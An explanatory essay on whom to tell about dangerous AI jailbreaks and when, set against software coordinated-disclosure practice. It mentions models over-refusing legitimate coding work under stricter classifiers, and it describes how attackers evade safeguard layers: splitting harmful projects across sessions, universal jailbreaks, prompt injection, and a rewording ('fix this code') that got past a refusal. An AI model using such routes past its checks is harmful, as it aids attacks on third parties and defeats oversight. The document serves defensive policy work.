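# Who should be told about a dangerous model jailbreak, and in what order

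## What is a dangerous jailbreak, and what is there to disclose?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output or actions that its developer wants it to refuse. Some jailbreaks only make a chatbot rude, but dangerous ones can give a stranger repeated help with breaking into computer systems or making a chemical weapon. Whoever finds a dangerous jailbreak (the finder) has information that the developer needs to fix the model and that an attacker could use the same day. The finder has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to tell each of them. Software security has worked on a similar problem since the 1980s and has fairly settled customs for handling it, while AI has few so far.

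### The layers around a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, including material on chemistry, biology and computer security. What they learn can help defenders or attackers, so developers add several safeguards to a model before selling access to it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists four kinds for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses much the same set.

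In safety training, or refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI measures this layer by attacking the model with the other safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, so about one in twelve got past its training. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Attacker programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the figures do not describe everyday use.

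A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes two that run in sequence. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies which kind of threat the response falls under and blocks it if the risk is high. In some higher-risk settings, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the response for a check.

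No classifier perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic sets its own to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. As a result, the model turned down some reasonable work that users asked for.

Access limits restrict who may use which version of a model. Anthropic gave only a few trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. OpenAI lets vetted security researchers and life-science organisations apply for more permissive settings, and makes its model more cautious for accounts that look risky. Monitoring works more slowly, by looking for patterns across many conversations, and can end in a ban. This matters because a patient attacker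 can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions spread over several sessions or accounts.

These layers fail separately, so a claim to have jailbroken a model means little unless we know which layers were running. A prompt may get past the refusal training but be stopped by a classifier. It may also get past both and produce an answer, but the attacker loses the account a day later. OpenAI relies on this in biology, where it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer. It hypothesizes that someone building a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. In cybersecurity, it prioritizes reusable attacks but also tracks failures on a single task if that task is an important step towards severe harm.

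### What makes one jailbreak worse than another

A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few harmful requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, in which the model does something within the safety margin, meaning something the classifiers should have blocked but that is very unlikely to do harm. In June 2026, a jailbreak that Anthropic classed as minor led the US government to restrict Fable 5.

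People define a "universal" jailbreak differently. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a single field, such as chemistry. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses a definition that is less strict about the success rate and extends to requests in unrelated fields. Its example is an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content. A finder who reports a universal jailbreak should therefore name the field and the success rate.

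The length of the task matters too. People now use models as agents, which run tools and work through long jobs with little supervision. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government body that tests AI models), likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe. Such a jailbreak carries a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, unlike a one-off toxic remark. Each exchange gives the safeguards another chance to catch the attempt, so a technique that works throughout a long task is more dangerous than one that yields a single reply.

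To be dangerous, a jailbreak must also leave the model able to give good answers. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), cites recent research in which the tax disappears as models grow more capable, and warns developers not to rely on it. The danger ultimately depends on the capability gain, or uplift, which is what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may provide no uplift.

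### Testers keep finding them

Developers pay or invite people to attack their models before and after release, a practice known as red-teaming. CNAS recounts a January 2026 result in which testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours to break Anthropic's defences. They found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one.

Three months later, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long agentic tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the technology news site The Decoder reports that UK AISI could not verify the final fix. The January and April results concern different companies' defences, so they don't show a decline. But CNAS thinks attackers gained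 ground between January and April, and credits a new attack technique that UK AISI developed in February.

OpenAI's next models did little better. Penligent, a security vendor citing the GPT-5.6 system card, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, and that the jailbreaks kept working over long tasks. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

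In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks, assembled mostly from publicly available techniques, against four models. Timm and colleagues found that 63 of the 1,000 attacks assembled at random were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, and 18 were universal jailbreaks of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 attacks that an experienced tester put together, 385 were universal jailbreaks of Grok and 231 were universal jailbreaks of Gemini. An attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak of Grok by random search, and about $278 to find one of Gemini.

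The same attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists, finding it this way would probably cost more than $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work. UK AISI, however, had repeatedly succeeded in attacking GPT-5.6. Two likely reasons for the difference are that OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks by then, and that FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are more powerful and more expensive. Finding no jailbreak in a test is therefore only weak evidence that a model can resist attacks the test left out.

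Fable 5 has a similarly mixed record. Before its launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking it. Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, and repeated at the end of June that it knew of none. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. CNAS does not call that jailbreak universal, so both accounts can be true, but a reader told only that there was "no universal jailbreak" would have overestimated how well the model resisted attack.

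The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are better. Four private red-teaming firms could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it make the model do something OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model competent. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack code, and the company put mitigations in place. One part of that effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

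Both companies expect more jailbreaks, so finders will continue to have something to disclose. OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type, and Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible. Both try to make jailbreaks harder to find, with some success. Davies describes the time needed to jailbreak models rising from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, although every system tested was eventually jailbroken.

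### Five things a finder can disclose

"Disclosing a jailbreak" can mean disclosing that it exists, which models it affects, how severe it is, the technique, or the harmful output.

The existence of a jailbreak is the least sensitive of these details, since developers already concede that jailbreaks exist. The names of the affected models are more sensitive. Publishing them shows other developers and customers where to look, but it also helps an attacker who has been refused by one model find a vulnerable one faster. A statement of severity helps people who cannot judge the technique themselves decide how fast to move, provided they trust whoever made the judgement.

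The developer most needs to know the technique. OpenAI asks its testers for records of their attacks so that it can reproduce them and fix the weakness. An attacker needs the technique too, so a finder who withholds a prompt's wording but explains the idea behind it keeps only part of the secret, and may give away more than intended. Timm and colleagues expected exact prompts from the internet to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts using the same ideas.

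Harmful output stays dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak. A better classifier stops the model from writing instructions for a weapon again, but it doesn't remove copies already in circulation. In cybersecurity, the output may also describe a flaw in somebody else's software, whose maintainers then also need to be told. During ordinary capability testing, without a jailbreak, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in an operating system. OpenAI reported them to the maintainers and didn't name the product in its public report.

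FAR.AI's handling of its July results shows how a finder can divide the items. The public got the number of jailbreaks, the names of the models, the estimated costs and abridged examples. The developers got the unredacted report before publication. Governments, AI safety institutes and established security researchers can request it if they give their name, organisation and intended use. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recommend a similar split for the non-disclosure agreements that developers ask finders to sign. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which explains the similarity. Under their proposal, full prompts and harmful outputs would stay private, but the finder could describe the work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed.

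### Who can do something with the news

Only some of the people who might hear of a jailbreak can make it less dangerous, and they need different items to do so.

| Party | What it can do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Try the technique on other models; report it or keep it quiet | Usually holds everything except a reliable view of severity |
| Developer | Change the safeguards, suspend accounts, withdraw the model | All five items |
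| Other developers | Test and fix their own models | The technique and its severity |
| Cloud hosts | Restrict the model or stop offering it | Existence, affected models, severity |
| Government | Test the jailbreak, help likely targets, restrict access | Existence, affected models, severity; the technique if it does the testing |
| Researchers | Check the fix, study defences | The technique |
| Users | Switch models, add checks of their own | Existence, affected models, severity |
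| Public | Press for better safeguards | Existence, affected models, severity in broad terms |

The developer has the most direct power to stop a jailbreak. After the June report about Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Other developers may have the same weakness without knowing it, since Timm and colleagues found that some components of their attacks worked broadly across models and fields.

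Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Fable 5 through their cloud services. These hosts can cut off access to the model but cannot repair it. However, all three also develop AI models, so a finder who alerts a host may be alerting the developer's competitor.

A government can reduce the danger without changing the model. CNAS notes that if a jailbreak unlocks help with cyberattacks, officials can work to harden the systems attackers are likely to target. CNAS also wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on models across the industry. Governments can go further and restrict a model, as the US did with Fable 5.

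Users and the public can't repair the model. A company that has built a product on it can switch to another model or add its own filter, and to do that it needs the model's name and a rough idea of the severity, but not the prompt. The public can put pressure on developers through buyers and lawmakers. FAR.AI publishes its rankings partly so that governments can write a minimum level of protection into their purchasing rules. This pressure changes products slowly, while attackers can read the rankings the day they appear.

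## Who hears first when the flaw is in ordinary software?

When someone finds a security flaw in ordinary software, the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the program) usually hears first, in private. The public hears later, often on a date the finder announced at the start. Other people may have a good reason to know before the public does, such as firms that build on the same code, operators of power stations, or a government. Security researchers still argue about this middle group, but most accept the rest of the practice, which they call coordinated disclosure.

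### From report to publication

The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, usually through a security email address or a bug tracker. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, sends a detailed technical description and the date on which it will publish, according to its public FAQ (Project Zero, 2019).

The vendor then acknowledges the report. If it doesn't, the finder can warn the vendor and publish anyway, or ask a coordinator for help. The oldest coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and then contact the vendor themselves.

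Next, the vendor reproduces the flaw and decides how urgent it is. Some vendors reply that there is no flaw, or that they won't fix it. Project Zero then publishes the details, reasoning that a bug doesn't need to be kept secret if the vendor doesn't consider it a security problem. The team believes this policy has made vendors check its reports more carefully.

If the vendor accepts the report, its engineers write and test a fix, often with the finder's help. Project Zero has seen first attempts that were incomplete and some that introduced a new flaw.

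When the patch is ready, the vendor issues an advisory with an identifier from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a shared catalogue that dates from 1999. Many vendors number their own flaws, and CERT/CC assigns a number when no affected vendor can or will. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes the system that has developed around these numbers: a standard name for each affected product, a category for the type of mistake, and a severity score. A hospital can therefore check the product names against its own machines without understanding the flaw.

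Full technical details come out with the advisory or some weeks later. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC credits the finder unless the finder declines, and posts the vendor's statement even if the vendor disputes the finding. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds one more stage, in which everyone involved urges users to install the patch and watches for problems.

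Two international standards cover the vendor's side of this. ISO/IEC 29147 (second edition, 2018) covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 (second edition, 2019) covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing the fix. Neither specifies how many days to wait before publishing a flaw, so finders and coordinators choose their own deadlines.

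### Secrecy against full disclosure

CERT/CC exists because of the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disabled a good part of the early internet in November 1988. For its first decade, the centre passed reports to vendors in confidence and generally published only once a fix existed. Some researchers thought this let vendors ignore problems indefinitely. From 1993, anyone could post the full details of a flaw to a mailing list called Bugtraq, with or without warning the vendor, a practice these researchers called full disclosure.

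People who favour secrecy argue that many attackers can't find flaws on their own, so early publication helps them attack before users have a patch. Later data partly support this argument. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that exploited flaws with published attack code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as exploited flaws without it. Some of that gap probably exists because people write attack code for the flaws most worth attacking.

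Supporters of full disclosure reply that users who know about a flaw can switch off the affected service, and that a vendor has little reason to hurry if the public doesn't know about it. They also doubt that secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers. When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's deadline to the rest of the company, it argued that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so skilled attackers often already know about a flaw in a prominent product.

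As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq on 3 October 2000 that it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. The delay still annoyed people who wanted immediate publication. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

The centre has kept the rule, but it publishes sooner when a threat is especially serious and later when the fix requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Its staff think that large organisations already struggle to meet the 45-day limit and that a shorter one wouldn't help. They also argue that people who find flaws and have no orderly way to publish them will release everything themselves to force the vendor to act.

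### The deadlines now

Project Zero has given vendors longer than CERT/CC does, but it has been strict about its deadlines. In January 2015, for the second time, it published a Microsoft flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched, and within two weeks it did the same to Apple (Lemos, 2015, *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*). One vendor's monthly update had been due two days after a deadline. The next month, Google began allowing up to 14 extra days to vendors with a patch nearly ready.

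In 2021 Project Zero adopted a "90+30" rule (Willis, 2021). A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the patch. If it didn't, Project Zero published them on day 90. Vendors had complained that attackers could use the details before most users had updated.

That rule ended on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero will publish 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. She argues that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Her team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can't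 negotiate over every one.

The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a sudden cut to the time limit would make some flaws public before anyone had fixed them. Engineers might also drop more severe bugs to work on the ones with a deadline, and some vendors might decide they could never meet the limit and stop trying. Project Zero is therefore lowering the limit in stages.

Three days later Anthropic, which reports flaws that its models find in other people's software, shortened its own limits. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day window was based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that two finders seldom discover the same bug. The company thinks neither is true any more. It also concedes that some of its serious reports have passed 90 days without publication, and it is giving the maintainers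 who received those reports another 30 days.

All of these bodies move faster if attackers are already using a flaw. Each extra day of silence lets attackers break into more devices. Google concedes that seven days may be too short to write a patch, but thinks it is long enough for a vendor to publish advice, such as to disable a service temporarily.

| Body | Usual limit in December 2026 | Limit if attackers are using the flaw | Announced change |
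|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually shorter, case by case | |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 7 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |

The case for shorter limits rests more on what these teams see in their own work than on industry-wide figures. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find software flaws, found no noticeable change in how long vendors take to fix flaws or attackers take to use them. Among flaws listed as attacked within 90 days of their public record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to mid-2026, so attackers were already fast before the recent models arrived. Vendors are still slow. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, and its latest median time to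 fix was 148 days, well past its own limit of 120, though that figure covers only 28 cases.

### Why a cooperative vendor still gets a deadline

Setting a deadline can help even when the vendor has answered politely and begun work, though it may seem rude. For over a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date, and many fixes took more than six months or never came.

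Even a cooperative vendor has other work to do, and its users bear most of the risk while they wait for a fix. Waiting does little harm if only the finder and the vendor know about the flaw, but neither can tell whether an attacker has found it too, and that becomes more likely every month. With a deadline set in advance, the finder also doesn't have to judge whether each vendor is really trying, or give a powerful company more time than a small one. Google says it treats all vendors equally and expects the same treatment for its own products.

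CERT/CC lists a vendor's silence, bad faith or denial among its reasons to publish earlier than agreed. It will also negotiate a later date with a vendor that needs one.

### Do deadlines speed up patches?

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which compared how long vendors took to patch flaws from the early 2000s when the flaws were public and when only the vendor knew about them. Publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch about two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of open-source patching, cites the 2010 paper's estimate that instant disclosure makes a fix arrive 35 days sooner.

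The comparison is difficult because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. In the raw data, public flaws took longer to patch. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses the data, suggests this is because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors hurry to fix those anyway. The post concludes that, after adjustment, privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model.

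That conclusion looks wrong. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means the patch arrives sooner, and the post's average for private reports is positive. Its results therefore seem to favour private reporting. The model also explains little of the variation, so it is weak evidence for either side.

A policy change at the Zero Day Initiative allowed a cleaner test. In August 2010 the Initiative, which had set no deadline until then, gave vendors six months to patch a flaw before it would publish. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, compared 56 flaws that the Initiative had reported about nine months before the announcement with 81 reported just after. The average time to publication fell from 189 days to 122, partly because the Initiative now published slow cases at around six months. But the share of flaws that vendors failed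 to patch within six months also fell, from 52% to 26%, and publishing slow cases sooner can't explain that.

The deadline led the Initiative to publish more flaws without a patch, 12 of the later ones compared with one of the earlier ones. McQueen and colleagues also doubted that vendors could meet much shorter limits. Of 473 flaws in the Initiative's records, only about 15% were published within 45 days.

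Project Zero's record is better, though it has no comparison group. Of the 1,927 flaws it handled between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the 14 extra days. The team published the other 60 without a patch. It argues that this does little harm, because a typical report describes only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and anyone able to do the rest of that work could probably find a substitute for the published flaw. This argument is weaker when the flaw is easy to use alone or the finder also publishes working attack code.

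On the whole, the evidence suggests that deadlines make vendors fix flaws faster, but it doesn't show that publication makes users install the fixes faster. Cyentia found that organisations took about 10 days longer to patch flaws when attack code came out first.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Many flaws affect more than one company, so someone has to choose which companies hear about them early. CERT/CC tells trusted people who can contribute to a solution, which may include unaffected vendors, outside experts, its sponsors, and critical infrastructure sites at risk. Project Zero normally tells only the vendor. It has seen wider sharing cause leaks and slow patches, and it thinks the choice of whom to tell is often inconsistent.

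Two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, tested both approaches. Modern processors save time by running some instructions before establishing whether the program needs them. Unneeded results are discarded but leave traces, which a malicious program can use to read passwords or keys it shouldn't have access to. Meltdown exposed the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel chips. Spectre let attackers make other programs leak their own memory, and affected nearly every modern processor.

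Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria, found the flaws independently. The chip makers couldn't fix everything themselves, so Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers were also told. The group planned to publish on 9 January 2018.

The largest cloud companies therefore had months to protect their customers, while many smaller hosts found out with everyone else. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, were told only in late December. CERT/CC and the developers of OpenBSD, a related system, got no warning. CERT/CC first advised people to replace their processors, but soon advised them to install the updates instead.

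The US government learned of the flaws when the news broke. Intel told Congress in February 2018 that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, because it had no sign that attackers were using them. Google's parent company said it had left that decision to the chip makers, as it usually does. By then the Wall Street Journal had reported that Intel gave early notice to some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, so Chinese officials could have heard before American ones.

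The embargo ended six days early, largely because Linux developers work in public. In late 2017 they rushed through a large change to how the system separates its own memory from programs' memory, with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and gave a technical reason that pointed towards the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, outlined the flaw on 2 January, and Google and the other researchers released the details the next day.

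Project Zero had waited 216 days instead of 90, one of ten extensions it lists in about 2,100 cases. The extension is easier to defend than the choice of recipients, because publishing in August 2017 would have left most of the world's computers without a patch. Each additional recipient could have leaked the flaw, but the clues that ended the embargo came from the repair work, which had to happen anyway. Giving smaller hosts and CERT/CC a week's notice would have added little risk and given them time to prepare. Telling the government carries a further risk, because agencies may keep flaws secret for their own use.

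### What the practice depends on

Coordinated disclosure works best when the flaw is a single, identifiable mistake. The vendor can reproduce it, give it a number and tell users which versions contain it. Cattell and Ghosh note that the steps to fix such flaws are usually clear. Spectre fit this pattern poorly because it came from a way of designing processors, and researchers kept finding variants for years.

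The fix also has to last. Once a vendor corrects a line of code, that attack should stop working on every updated machine, and publishing the details does far less harm. Even in ordinary software, people disagree about when a flaw counts as fixed. Silvanovich reports that her team often exchanged several messages with a vendor about whether a single bug was fixed. Under the new policy, the answer no longer affects the publication date.

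The people involved must also keep the flaw secret, which is getting harder. Stanley, a coordinator for large open-source projects that limit embargoes to 90 days, writes in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that a flood of reports has led to more accidental leaks, and that developers paste embargoed flaws into public AI services to get help with fixes. He considered making some reports public on arrival so that more volunteers could help. Colleagues replied that new data takes about six months to reach the public models, longer than any of the embargoes, and that finding the same bug with a model still takes time and money. Stanley kept the embargoes but asks colleagues to use them only when necessary.

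Finally, users have to be able to install the fix. A patch for a chip's driver may go from the chip maker to a phone maker before it reaches anyone's phone, and Willis (2025) doesn't count the flaw as fixed until then. Since July 2025, Project Zero has therefore named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting each flaw, without giving technical details. The phone maker then knows to expect a patch, and an attacker learns very little. The team was still updating its *Reporting Transparency* list in November 2026.

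Large organisations can be slow to patch even when a patch is available. *Speedrunning the Maze* covers seven years of one large organisation's records on 81 security advisories. When an advisory required patching, the median time to finish was 13.2 days. The organisation finished within the industry-recommended 48 hours in 16% of cases, and within a week in 32%.

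## Where do model jailbreaks differ from software flaws?

Coordinated disclosure suits a flaw that the vendor can locate, fix permanently and patch on users' machines before the details become public. Jailbreaks rarely meet all of those conditions. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, attributes this to the fact that models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so their weaknesses are often hard to identify precisely but easy to exploit. Some of these differences are reasons to publish sooner than with software, while others are reasons to wait or to tell fewer people.

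### Can a developer fix a jailbreak?

A software patch usually corrects a mistake in the code, but a jailbreak can seldom be fixed by correcting a line of code. The developer instead trains the model or a classifier to recognise the attack, and some attempts still get through. Suppose a new classifier stops 99% of attempts that use a certain technique. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and bans the account first. A stricter classifier would stop more attacks but also refuse more legitimate work, as happened when Anthropic added a stricter classifier to Fable 5.

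Google concludes that jailbreaks don't belong in a disclosure programme. Its criteria for rewarding reports about its AI products excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session (Google, 2023). It kept the exclusion in October 2025, when it launched a separate AI bounty that pays up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for problems with a model's content, which users should report from inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's reason, that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

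In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested such a method on six known jailbreak strategies. They took one successful example of each strategy, had a language model write 1,000 variations on it, and retrained a classifier on the results. New attacks that used the same strategies then succeeded 99.6% less often. Attacks that used altered versions of the strategies, such as hiding the request in Morse code instead of a simple cipher, succeeded 93.6% less often. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

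The experiment used models from 2024, and the team chose the altered versions in advance. A real attacker could keep adjusting a prompt until it got past the new classifier. UK AISI repeatedly succeeded against GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had blocked its earlier attacks, which suggests that skilled attackers do this.

Google is probably right that no quick fix will end jailbreaks, but a quick fix can make one technique much less useful. The developer needs an example of the technique to build that fix, which is a good reason to tell the developer at once. A finder who waits for a complete fix before publishing anything may wait forever. There is more reason to withhold the technique itself, since attackers can use it as a starting point for variants even after the developer has blocked the original.

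### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, within hours if the fix is ready. Project Zero used to allow people 30 days to install a patch, but a hosted model doesn't need that delay. If this were the only difference, the deadline for jailbreaks could be shorter than the one for software flaws.

Central control also makes the developer's work harder to check. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users often can't tell which version of a model they are using, and that outsiders can't reproduce a problem once the developer has changed the model. A later version may also bring the weakness back. Other online services have the same problems.

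The finder should therefore record the model, the date and the full exchange before reporting anything. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the model's version and how the finder accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product.

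Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't add a classifier to their copies, monitor their use or ban them. An attacker may not need a jailbreak, because they can fine-tune the model (train it further) until it stops refusing. Some developers try to prevent this by removing dangerous material from the training data. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that such filtering worked on open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning may undo it.

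The best time to report a weakness in an open-weight model is before its release, because afterward the developer can only improve the next version. Companies that host the model for others can still put their own classifier in front of it, so they have a stronger claim to an early warning than they would with a closed model.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) suggests that flaws nobody can patch, especially in open models, may need longer disclosure timelines. A longer wait only postpones the harm unless somebody uses the time, for example to secure the systems that attackers would target. Publishing a prompt for a model that anyone can retrain gives attackers little they didn't already have, unless the technique also works on hosted models. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that people with access to a model's files can use them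 to search for attacks that transfer to other models.

Open-weight models also limit how long it is useful to keep a hosted model's jailbreak secret. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, and found it about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. If that gap holds, help that now requires jailbreaking a hosted model may be available from a downloaded one within a year.

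### Who can use a public warning?

Attackers who exploit a software flaw usually target the people who run the software. After a public warning, those people can install a patch or switch the program off. With a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the victim may have no connection to the developer. For example, the attacker might use the model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital can't repair the model, and knowing the prompt wouldn't protect it. At most, it benefits from a general warning that attackers have gained a new ability.

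Publishing the technique therefore protects almost nobody directly, though it may help researchers and pressure the developer. This is the strongest reason to tell the public later than is usual in software security, and to give earlier notice to those who can protect the likely victims.

Prompt injection is more like a software flaw. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI assistant that reads them acts against its own user. The user can protect themselves by disconnecting the assistant from their email. Google's bounty covers many of these attacks, so its rules roughly separate harm to the user from harm to outsiders. But harm to outsiders can be much worse, so this distinction is a poor guide to which reports are urgent.

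A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so *Policy Pulse* calls universal jailbreaks coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. If the finder publishes as soon as one company has a fix, attackers can use the jailbreak on the other companies' models.

### Evidence that varies, and evidence that is dangerous

A language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that fails once may work a minute later. If a technique succeeds in one of every 20 attempts on average, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may reply in good faith that the report is wrong.

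Proving that a fix works takes even more attempts. If the technique fails ten times in a row after the fix, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to fail about 300 times in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. The finder should report how many attempts succeeded and how many failed. It is also risky to tie the publication date to everyone agreeing that the problem is fixed, since they may never agree. Project Zero stopped doing this for ordinary bugs.

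A jailbreak's output can also be dangerous to share. A researcher who has broken into a computer can prove it harmlessly, for instance by making the machine open its calculator. A researcher who says that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent has no equally harmless proof, because someone has to judge whether the instructions would work, and anyone who receives them could leak them.

Some model output is illegal to possess. Laws on child sexual abuse material can apply regardless of the holder's motive, yet Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems gave any guidance about such material.

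A finder can sometimes demonstrate a jailbreak without harmful output by using the technique on a harmless request that the classifiers also block. This shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the model can give dangerous help. A coordinator or another developer can often start work with this weaker evidence, and only the few people who must judge the danger need to see harmful output.

### When people dispute that it is a flaw

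The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. A jailbreak may harm none of these. It can leave the company's data private and its service running normally, while the model helps someone attack a third party. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Of the policies that addressed jailbreaks, only 27% accepted reports of them, compared with 91% for problems defined by traditional security goals.

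Even experts who have read the same report can disagree. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international disclosure standards, describes the paper behind the June dispute in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but agreed when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its answers into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several manual steps.

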